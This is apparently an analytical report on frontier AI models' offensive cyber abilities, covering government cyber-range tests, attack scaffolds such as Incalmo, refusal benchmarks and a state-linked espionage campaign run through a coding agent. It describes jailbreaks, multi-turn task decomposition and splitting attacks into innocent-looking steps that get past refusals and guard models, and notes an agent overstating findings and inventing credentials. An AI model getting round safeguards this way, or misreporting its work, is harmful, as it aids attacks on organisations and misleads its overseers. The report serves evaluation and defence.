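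The effects of other differences from a real company are harder to judge. The simulated network was small, used no cloud services and had no real users. The models therefore had less to search through but also fewer weaknesses to exploit, since attackers often get in through employees and old, forgotten systems. The models had no internet access. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human directing the agent might have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks they support OpenAI's decision to place the models in its highest category of cyber risk. The National Cyber Security Centre titled its 2026 publication on the advance *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

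During the test, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned in different places, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen an agent behave this way in its earlier ranges. This is a sophisticated form of adaptation to feedback, and forming hypotheses worth testing also takes a lot of security knowledge. An agent can follow the planted route in The Last Ones by finding known kinds of weakness and persisting. In Zero Energy, it must also work out an attack that nobody prepared for it.

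GPT-5.6 Sol can clearly carry out some long attacks. In Irregular's tests, for example, it scored 27% on the long scenarios, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The two models differed more on Zero Energy, where Sol always failed and Astra succeeded in every run that wasn't cut short. Zero Energy alone therefore suggests a sharper threshold between the models than Irregular's results do.

Both sets of results could be accurate. Zero Energy is a single network, and it may contain one obstacle that Astra can reliably get past and Sol can't. A moderate difference in ability would then produce success rates of 100% and 0%. Irregular's scenarios contain many different obstacles, some of which Sol can overcome, so the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in results. Sol may also have been on course to succeed but run out of time, since AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different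 prompting might have been enough. Knowing how far Sol got in each run would help to decide between these explanations.

A difference in tool calling is unlikely to explain the gap between Sol and Astra. Sol succeeded in 94% of its attempts at single network tasks, which would be impossible if it often failed to produce working tool calls. The gap must come from a more advanced ability, such as discovering new flaws, making fewer errors or recovering from them.

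### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The most capable models are closed, which allows oversight only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI measures this delay by matching a new open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar performance and comparing their release dates.

In July 2026, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, where it performed more like Opus 4.5, released the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, also lagged further behind on long attacks. It was five months behind on narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones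 it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model for cybersecurity.

These estimates may slightly exaggerate the gap, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Someone who planned to use one for an attack could spend weeks adapting it. Matching release dates is also imprecise, and two models that get equally far on one range may differ on another.

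Open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, though this helps only if the model has some chance of success.

Kimi K3, released in July, fitted the same pattern. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16, five months after Opus 4.6 came out. By then the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, so open-weight models were reaching the closed models' earlier results while the closed models moved further ahead.

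AISI had warned in July that the gap so far did not show whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. In December, AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made it available for download in November. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, though the abilities now available to anyone with suitable hardware were considerably greater than before.

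The new ranges have stronger security than The Last Ones, with basic measures such as real-time antivirus software. On the first, called Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10 (Data Governance Signal, *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*). Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version of this range. Both models ran in the same agent setup (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*), which makes this a fairer comparison than most. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about 42 dollars (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

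Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy. Kimi K3.1 Pro can therefore attack a small network with basic protection, with a modest chance of success on each attempt, but it has not matched the Astra models' results on a more secure one. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. That estimate assumes developers of open-weight models can reproduce the latest jump as quickly as the previous one, and AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change.

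## How much depends on the software around the model

AISI used one particular scaffold when it found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete The Last Ones. AI companies nevertheless attach their capability thresholds to the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have all published safety frameworks, describes a cybersecurity threshold as the point at which a model's capabilities may require further testing or stronger safeguards. But if new software can enable the same model to complete a task it previously failed, the threshold may belong to the model and its software together.

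How much the software matters depends partly on what it does. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes general scaffolding, such as a command line and a file system, from scaffolding built for one family of tasks. A general scaffold lets the model act but contains little that would help with a particular attack, while a task-specific scaffold can carry out part of the attack itself.

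### Incalmo

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic developed Incalmo, a task-specific scaffold for attacking networks. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first ran existing hacking agents on ten simulated networks, and almost all of them failed. The best was a simple scaffold that gave the model a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help. Depending on the model and network, 47–90% of what the model tried was irrelevant to a successful attack, and it got the commands wrong in 6–41% of the relevant tasks. Output from earlier commands also piled up in the model's context, which probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

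Incalmo instead has the model decide what to do next by choosing from five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network or copying data out of it. Ordinary programs then carry out the task, using known exploits where necessary. Other software records what the attack has uncovered, so the model can look up a fact instead of searching through everything it has read.

Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the simple scaffold on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, using Claude Sonnet 4 with both. The model had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network. A network counted as a success if at least one attempt captured one important asset, such as a sensitive database. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three without it. This measure is lenient. With Incalmo, the model captured every important asset on only nine networks, though it captured at least one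 in all five attempts on 28. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The choice of model made little difference when the models used Incalmo. Singer and colleagues ran it with ten models on the original ten networks, and each model, including the small GPT-4o mini, succeeded on between six and nine. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on two. In the simulation of one company, Sonnet 4 extracted a single file without Incalmo, while the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 extracted every database with it.

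The researchers removed parts of Incalmo to find out which ones mattered. When the models could no longer look up recorded facts and possible routes through the network, they succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When the researchers replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. Incalmo's own programs performed the same kinds of action, so the models evidently could not combine them into a complete attack. However, restricting the models to those 19 actions may have contributed to the failures, since Sonnet 4 had done slightly better with an ordinary command line.

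The model still had to choose what to do next. In one run, Sonnet 4 took over a web server, found that it gave no further access, and switched to another that did. Caldera, an established attack program with a library of over 1,000 actions and no language model, failed on all ten networks. But Caldera did not have Incalmo's five tasks, so its failure does not show that a simple rule-based planner would fail with them. Singer and colleagues also got no meaningful results from the open-weight models they tried, versions of DeepSeek and Llama 3, which did not follow instructions or execute commands correctly. Some minimum skill with tools therefore seems to have been necessary.

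The networks had no defenders, and all the attacks relied on known flaws. Anthropic adds, in a summary of an earlier version of the study, that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. In that version, six models attacked ten networks. With Incalmo, they fully compromised five and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 extracted any data, a single file.

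### A newer model without the toolkit

A year later, a newer model could do part of what had required Incalmo. In January 2026, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. With a command line and standard security tools, Sonnet 3.5 explored its own machine, wrongly concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without looking for the target. With Incalmo, it took data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5, using only the command line and standard tools, recognised a well-known flaw from its training, wrote a working exploit and extracted data from at least two databases.

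Without the Incalmo toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network, but it still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in the follow-up. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary that the model could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit. The newer model could therefore do some of the software's work itself, but on the Equifax network it was less thorough without Incalmo than the older model was with it.

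Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for this attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. This somewhat overstates Sonnet 3.5's strategic ability. Strategy is much easier when the model chooses among five tasks and other software has already identified the vulnerable machines. Without that help, Sonnet 3.5 failed at strategy too, misjudging its situation and stopping before it found anything to attack.

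### The Cyber Weapon Index

The consulting company Booz Allen, a major US defence contractor, tried to measure what models can do with as little software as possible. Its Cyber Weapon Index, launched in September 2026, initially covered 18 American and Chinese models. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), each model controlled an attacker's machine and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no additional scaffolding. (Some program still had to run the commands and return the results, so this is better understood as a minimal scaffold than as none.)

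The index is the average of two scores. The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. One test uses a flaw planted in a small program, and the other uses a real flaw in a large library. The attack score measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a defended network, with and without a stolen login. Booz Allen based this score on network logs and other records rather than the model's own account.

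| Model | Vulnerability research | Attack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Mythos took full control of the network on every attempt when it started with a stolen login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. Sonnet 5 ranked 15th, but Booz Allen reports that "Claude Sonnet" rivalled Mythos's performance once the company paired it with an attack harness, software that connected it to tools and memory and helped it recover from failures. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* takes this to mean that the harness closed the entire 67-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Mythos.

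Booz Allen's report does not support a claim that precise. It doesn't specify which version of Sonnet the company used, although Sonnet 5 is the only one in the ranking. It also gives no score or number of attempts for the run with the harness. Half of the index comes from vulnerability research, where Sonnet 5 scored zero. If the harness had raised Sonnet 5's attack score to Mythos's 86 and left the zero unchanged, the model's index would have been 43, enough for fourth place but far below 80. The claim probably refers to the intrusion alone.

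Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. In its press release, Booz Allen (2026) introduced the index together with Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents, and said that the system had replaced the model as the unit of risk. The more dangerous ordinary models seem when someone adds cheap software, the more customers may want such a product. The finding may still be true, and Incalmo's results make it plausible, but outsiders can't check the harness claim. The report also contains an inconsistency, which The Next Web noticed too. It describes a real flaw on which nine leading models all scored zero, then credits Anthropic's leading models with finding it.

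By October 28, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, still without additional scaffolding. Claude Opus 5 now ranked first. It had taken full control of the network in every attempt, both with and without a login. The company placed three models at its autonomous level. The highest attack score for a Chinese model had risen from 47 to 70, set by GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers. Whether or not the harness helped Sonnet, some newer models could complete this attack without one.

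### Which additions help

Incalmo and Booz Allen's harness each combine several functions, so their results don't show which ones matter most. Huang, Dave and colleagues studied five functions separately in *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025). They started with three hacking agents, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, and measured the share of subtasks each completed on practice machines. Then they added a shared memory, messages between the agent's components, a check on whether each tool call was appropriate, planning that could change after a setback, and monitoring of events as they happened.

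| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks completed at first | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Messages between components | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Checks on tool calls | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

On average, adaptive planning added about 19 percentage points, messages between components 15, checks on tool calls 11, shared memory 10 and real-time monitoring 5. If these figures are right, an agent gains more from changing its plan when something fails than from using its tools more carefully. That would fit Deng and colleagues' study of 200 failed attacks, in most of which the agent already had the tools and knowledge it needed.

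However, each agent's starting rate and five gains add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if Huang and colleagues had measured each addition separately. They may have added the functions one after another until the agent completed everything, but then each gain would depend on the order, and the last function could add only whatever was left. People also intervened when agents got stuck, so the starting rates do not measure fully autonomous performance. The study is reasonable evidence that the additions helped, but weak evidence of how much each one contributed.

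A cleaner method is to test every combination of components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did this with planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation, which gives $2^5 = 32$ versions of an agent, and found that components can interfere with one another. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on the long tasks in *LOCA-bench* (2026) inside Anthropic's fuller agent framework than without it. The framework encouraged the model to hand work to several copies of itself, and on some tasks the copies lacked the tools they needed.

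On capture-the-flag tasks, the choice of scaffold has mattered, but much less than it did for Incalmo. *CTFusion* (2026) tested three models with different hacking scaffolds on NYU CTF Bench, a standard collection of competition tasks. GPT-4.1 with the EnIGMA scaffold solved the most tasks, at 19.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with D-CIPHER solved the fewest, at 10.6%. That difference reflects both the model and the scaffold. Even the best combination failed on about four-fifths of the tasks, so none of these scaffolds could make up for what the models lacked. The models ranked in the same order on live competitions, which suggests that the difference between them was not specific to one benchmark.

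Specialised software may not be necessary for tasks like these. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built several hacking agents of increasing complexity and compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 30 web challenges. Claude Code solved 19, about as many as the specialised agents, and all the agents struggled with the same kinds of challenge.

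In software engineering, switching between good general scaffolds can have very little effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models for 2.7%, and those between scaffolds for only 0.3%. But one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. All three scaffolds let the model run commands and left the reasoning to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about software like Incalmo that takes over part of the job.

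### Revealing an ability or supplying it

If a model fails in one scaffold and succeeds in another, the second scaffold may have revealed an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. A scaffold that supplies an ability does part of the task for the model, although the model still has to know what result it wants.

Some scaffolds clearly just help the model use abilities it already has. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) describes how Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, used a simple ReAct agent and a prompt to plan first. It scored 95% on a set of hacking exercises where the previous record was 72%. A loop and an instruction to plan contain no knowledge of hacking, so that knowledge must have come from the model. The earlier record may have used a different model, in which case the scaffold doesn't account for the whole gain. In the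 ToolMaze experiments, the warning that tools might fail nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's average, though it contained no instructions for doing the tasks.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office work in simulated email, calendar and similar services, found that scaffolding had a large effect. Without instructions about the services, models ended 39–65% of their runs within three steps. With full scaffolding, the top five models completed 53–63% of the tasks, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. *ClawsBench* describes the low scores without scaffolding as an "information floor" rather than a limit on capability. The models lacked information about their environment and what they could use in it, as Sonnet 3.5 did when it mistook its own machine for the whole environment.

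Incalmo's programs select and run exploits, so the model doesn't need to know how to write one. Swapping the model helps test whether a scaffold supplies ability or only reveals it. If it only reveals ability, stronger models should usually keep their lead, but if it supplies what weaker models lack, the gap should shrink. With Incalmo, ten models of very different strengths each succeeded on six to nine of ten networks. This test isn't conclusive, because the gap also shrinks when a task is easy for every model, but here the task was easy only because of Incalmo.

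Another of Singer and colleagues' experiments suggests that Incalmo did some of both. They had Sonnet 3.5 do the work of Incalmo's programs as well as the planning, on three networks. When it took over all five kinds of task, it failed on every network. When it took over just one, it could succeed on all three, depending on which task it was. Sonnet 3.5 therefore had some of the necessary skills, but it could not perform all of them well enough in the same attack. (The researchers allowed it only ten interactions per task, so it might have done better with more.)

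Nobody outside Booz Allen can tell whether its harness mainly kept Sonnet from losing track of its goal or supplied ready-made attacks. In the first case, the model would be more capable than its score of 13 suggested. In the second, the result with the harness would reflect the engineers' skill more than the model's.

### What this means for testing before release

To the extent that scaffolds reveal ability a model already has, a low score in a poor scaffold underestimates the model. The ability is there at release, and anyone who later writes better software can use it. Evaluators should therefore put serious effort into elicitation, which means getting the best performance they can from a model, and leave a safety margin for what they miss. The margin needs to be larger for open-weight models because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If it hosts the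 model itself, it can retest the model and tighten access when a better scaffold appears.

To the extent that scaffolds supply ability, even a perfect test of the model alone would miss some of the danger. A model could be harmless when its developer tests it and part of a dangerous system six months later, because somebody else wrote the missing software. But counting every success with a specialised scaffold against the model would put the threshold very low. GPT-4o mini could attack most of the ten networks with Incalmo, and withholding a new model on those grounds would achieve little if an attacker could get the same result with an old one. It is more useful to ask how much the new model adds for an attacker who already has the scaffold.

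Evaluators can measure how much a model's performance depends on the software around it, called a scaffold, by testing the model in a minimal scaffold, the best general one they can find, and the strongest specialised ones publicly available. They can run an older model in the same scaffolds for comparison. If the new model succeeds in the minimal scaffold, almost any user could get the same performance. If it succeeds only in a specialised scaffold, an attacker has to obtain or build that software first. This may not be much of an obstacle, since Singer and colleagues have published the code for Incalmo, one such scaffold. If the older model does just as well in the specialised scaffold, the new one adds little to that risk.

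The general scaffold requires little from the attacker. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave 2026 models an off-the-shelf agent. These agents solved hacking challenges that people in an earlier RAND study had struggled with even when helped by 2025 models. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more, though their combined effect is what matters to someone with no hacking skills.

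A threshold can still apply to a model if it specifies the scaffold and the token budget. Without them, a claim such as "this model can take over a small network" is incomplete. The amount of software a model needs changes with each generation. Sonnet 3.5 needed Incalmo to attack the simulated Equifax network, while Sonnet 4.5 sometimes succeeded without it. Success with a specialised scaffold can therefore give early warning of what later models may do with a command line.

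## Ability, refusal and recorded misuse

Misuse of AI agents depends on what the agent can do, what it agrees to do, and what a determined user can get it to do after it refuses. The cyber ranges mostly measure what the agent can do, which is why AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards before running the Astra models on Zero Energy. Other tests, whose scores are easy to misread, leave refusals in place and measure how much harm an agent does when someone asks for it.

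### Two reasons for a low harm score

A test of this kind gives an agent harmful tasks and scores how much of each one it completes. There are four possible combinations of ability and willingness:

| | Agrees | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Completes the task: high harm score | Low harm score, but only while the refusal holds |
| **Unable** | Tries and fails: low harm score | Low harm score, and would fail anyway |

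A low score can therefore mean that the agent refused or that it lacked the ability to do the task. Anyone who gets past a capable agent's refusal can use it to do harm. If an agent agrees but fails, refusing would prevent little harm for now, though a better scaffold or the next model could make it succeed.

Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the agent a harmless version of each task. *SEAM* (2026) did this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, set to high effort, carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs. That looks like excellent behaviour, but in 93% of the runs it went round in circles until it hit the step limit. Three of the five proprietary models in that part of the test completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions, so their low harm scores came partly from not getting much done. (The harm in *SEAM* appears on the screen and not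 in the user's request, so it is not a test of misuse, but the scoring problem is the same.)

Even a refusal can be ambiguous. A model that refuses to send a threatening email only because it has no email tool may send one once it has the tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals by whether the stated reason is the harm, a lack of the necessary tools, both or neither.

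### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scores refusal and competence separately. It divides 110 harmful tasks equally among 11 categories, including cybercrime, fraud, harassment, drugs and disinformation. Each task has four versions with different amounts of detail and help, and requires between two and eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so no real emails are sent.

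In one task, the user wants the agent to find a forger and order a fake passport. In the harmless version, the user wants the agent to find the consulate's website and report a lost passport. A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The agent gets partial credit for passing some of the checks.

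The researchers tested 15 models. Five of them illustrate the range of results when the user simply made the request:

| | Harm score | Refused | Score when it did not refuse | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 0.8% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
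| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |

If $r$ is the share of tasks a model refuses and $c$ is its average score on the rest, then its harm score is roughly

$$H \approx (1 - r) \times c.$$

The formula is approximate because an agent can earn some credit before it refuses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it gives 14.8% × 91.0%, or 13.5%. For Llama 3.1 70B it gives 29.5% × 45.7%, which is also 13.5%. The two models look equally safe by harm score, but for different reasons. Claude was good at the tasks and usually refused them, while Llama refused less often and did badly even on harmless tasks. The Llama models' apparent safety came partly from a basic tool-use failure, since they often didn't write tool calls in the format the test required.

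Andriushchenko and colleagues then tried the same generic jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, on every model. Claude's refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7%, and its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. Llama's harm score rose only from 14.0% to 15.0%. It still refused about 63% of the tasks and scored only 40.3% on the others. The jailbreak did not make the models noticeably less competent. Claude scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, almost exactly its score on the harmless ones.

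A model's score on the tasks it did not refuse is less reliable than it looks, because its refusals determine which tasks count. Claude's 91.0% comes from about 39 of the 264 public tasks, many of them versions of one another. On a private set of 132 tasks, withheld to keep them out of training data, Claude refused 73.5% and scored only 37.4% on the rest. With the jailbreak, it refused few of the private tasks and scored 80.7%. The harmless tasks are a better guide to ability, since models rarely refuse them.

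Some failures are neither a clear refusal nor a clear lack of ability. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a request for a post encouraging self-harm and then wrote one discouraging it. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo failed for more ordinary reasons, often inventing inputs for a tool and recovering from the resulting error less well than GPT-4o. This agrees with the hacking studies, in which stronger models adapted better to what a tool returned.

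In 2024, refusal training did not fully transfer from chatbots to agents. When the researchers rewrote 76 of the tasks to require only a written answer, GPT-4o refused 72.7% of them, compared with 50.0% of the agent versions. A company that tested only the chat versions would have overestimated how often its agent refused.

The tasks are fairly easy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the simulated tools as proxies for harm. A high score means that an agent will attempt crimes when asked and can use several tools, but not that it could obtain a convincing fake passport.

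### Persistent users and disguised tasks

AgentHarm's simulated user asks only once, but a real user can rephrase the request or ask for one piece at a time. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, a system that simulates a more persistent user. One model divides a harmful task into phases, and another works through them in conversation with the agent. Two more models check whether the agent has refused and whether it has finished the phase. STING tries up to ten plans for each task, with up to ten turns per plan. It uses AgentHarm's scoring and tasks, which cover fraud and harassment as well as hacking.

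| Average score | One request | STING | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (open-weight) | 35.1% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 31.2% | 61.8% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% | – |

Qwen3-Next, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 were almost equally good at the harmless tasks, so the differences between their harm scores must come mostly from differences in refusal. STING brought Qwen3-Next's harm score close to its score on the harmless tasks, which means its refusals gave little protection against a persistent user. GPT-5.1's refusals still prevented more than half of what it could do.

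The comparison between one request and STING somewhat favors STING, which counts the best result from up to ten plans. Extra attempts usually raise a score, just as pass@5 is higher than pass@1. They cannot explain the whole increase, since an older multi-turn method designed for chatbots tried up to five plans and did worse than a single request. The model that plans the phases also does some of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have to do, much as Incalmo did for hacking agents. Part of the increase may come from this help rather than from weaker refusals.

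How long a model holds out also matters. Let $\text{Dis}(s)$ be the probability that at least one of the first $s$ plans succeeds. Talokar and colleagues add these probabilities up to the limit of $S$ plans:

$$\text{RMJD}(S) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{Dis}(s).$$

Suppose STING eventually succeeds on half the tasks with each of two models, but its successes all come on the first plan with one model and on the tenth with the other. The sums for restricted mean jailbreak discovery are then 5 and 0.5, respectively. The second model is safer because many users would give up before the tenth plan, and the company would have nine more chances to notice those who kept trying.

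The team also tried some simple defences on Qwen3-Next. An instruction to behave safely in the agent's standing prompt cut its harm score under STING by 37% on average and its score on harmless tasks by about 6%. A filter that screened the user's messages for attempted jailbreaks cut the English harm score by only 3.8%. The instruction is useful to a company that offers an agent to the public, but it doesn't stop people who run their own agents, because they write the standing prompt themselves.

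*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks whose harmful purpose is hard to see. Each of its 2,653 cases consists of steps that look like ordinary technical work but together cause harm, such as taking private data or damaging a system. All ten categories concern computer systems, with no separate category for fraud or harassment. The researchers ran mostly open-weight models in three agent frameworks, and another model judged from the record of each run whether the agent had done the harm.

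| Runs judged harmful | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Kimi-K2 carried out the harmful task in a quarter of runs in Claude Code and nine-tenths in another framework. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model's safety training does not reliably make the whole agent safe. That is probably right, but AgentHazard reports neither a refusal rate nor a score on harmless tasks, so the cause of its low numbers is unclear. Kimi-K2 may have refused more often in Claude Code, or it may have worked badly in software designed for another company's models. Its successor, Kimi-K2.5, carried out the harmful task in 78.3% of runs there, which could be due to weaker refusals, greater skill or both.

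The results for filters are easier to interpret. The researchers gave the task descriptions to four guard models, which are classifiers trained to flag harmful text. When shown only the first step, none flagged more than 5% of the cases, and when shown all the steps, the best flagged 27%. A safeguard that reads only the instructions will miss most tasks of this kind, so safeguards also need to monitor what the agent does.

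Agents also refuse some kinds of harm much more readily than others. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of the harassment and abuse tasks but 5.9% of the tasks about spreading false information. Commercial agents mostly reacted to obvious malice, such as threats, and seldom to harm that looked like an everyday action. Four small open-weight models refused none of the tasks.

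### What a refusal rate leaves out

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that the model itself did not refuse fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Someone who can keep trying has a better chance of avoiding refusal than the 91.5% refusal rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through about 59% of the time, since $1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$. But attempts are not independent, and a model that refuses one version of a request may refuse them all. A request the model does not refuse may also yield nothing useful.

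Refusal is only one layer of protection for a hosted model. OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for cyber abuse, reviews activity afterwards, makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers risky, and initially limits Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. All of these layers affect what a user can obtain, and the 91.5% describes just one of them. OpenAI expected the layers to obstruct some legitimate security work at launch.

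Refusal rates vary greatly with the test. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) gave eight models from American companies 20 hacking challenges, five times each. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, while six models refused 5% or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of three that never refused, yet it had the lowest harm score of the five models in the STING study. This is probably because AgentHarm's requests are openly malicious, whereas a hacking task looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a tester with the owner's permission. The researchers wanted agents to look for signs that they were attacking a real system in use, and to stop if they found any. This happened in only 18 of the 800 runs.

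OpenAI's figures also do not show how open-weight models behave, because other companies trained those models differently. Many of them do refuse malicious requests as released. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compared one of them with GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 254 malicious agent tasks. The four models fully refused between 46.9% and 62.2% of the tasks. Most of the tasks were direct requests rather than jailbreaks, so these figures are not comparable with OpenAI's.

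Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retry a request as often as they like and, with enough computing power, train the model to refuse less. A high refusal rate is therefore a real but partial obstacle to misuse of a hosted model, while for an open-weight model it mostly describes what happens to users who make no effort to change the model. Tests of an open-weight model's ability are a better guide to what a determined attacker can obtain from it.

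### An espionage campaign run through an agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work.

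The human operators chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen logins to go further, and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

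The group wrote its own framework around Claude, mostly to connect it to ordinary open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol. The framework divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, which is also what made AgentHazard's cases hard to detect. Claude made the tool calls and responded to the results, while the framework did part of the planning by tracking the attack's progress and deciding when to start the next phase. Claude was capable of the work, and it failed to refuse partly because the operators misled it about the purpose. Anthropic eventually noticed the operation because it was so sustained, and banned the accounts over the following ten days.

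Claude made mistakes that a competent human attacker would probably have avoided. It frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

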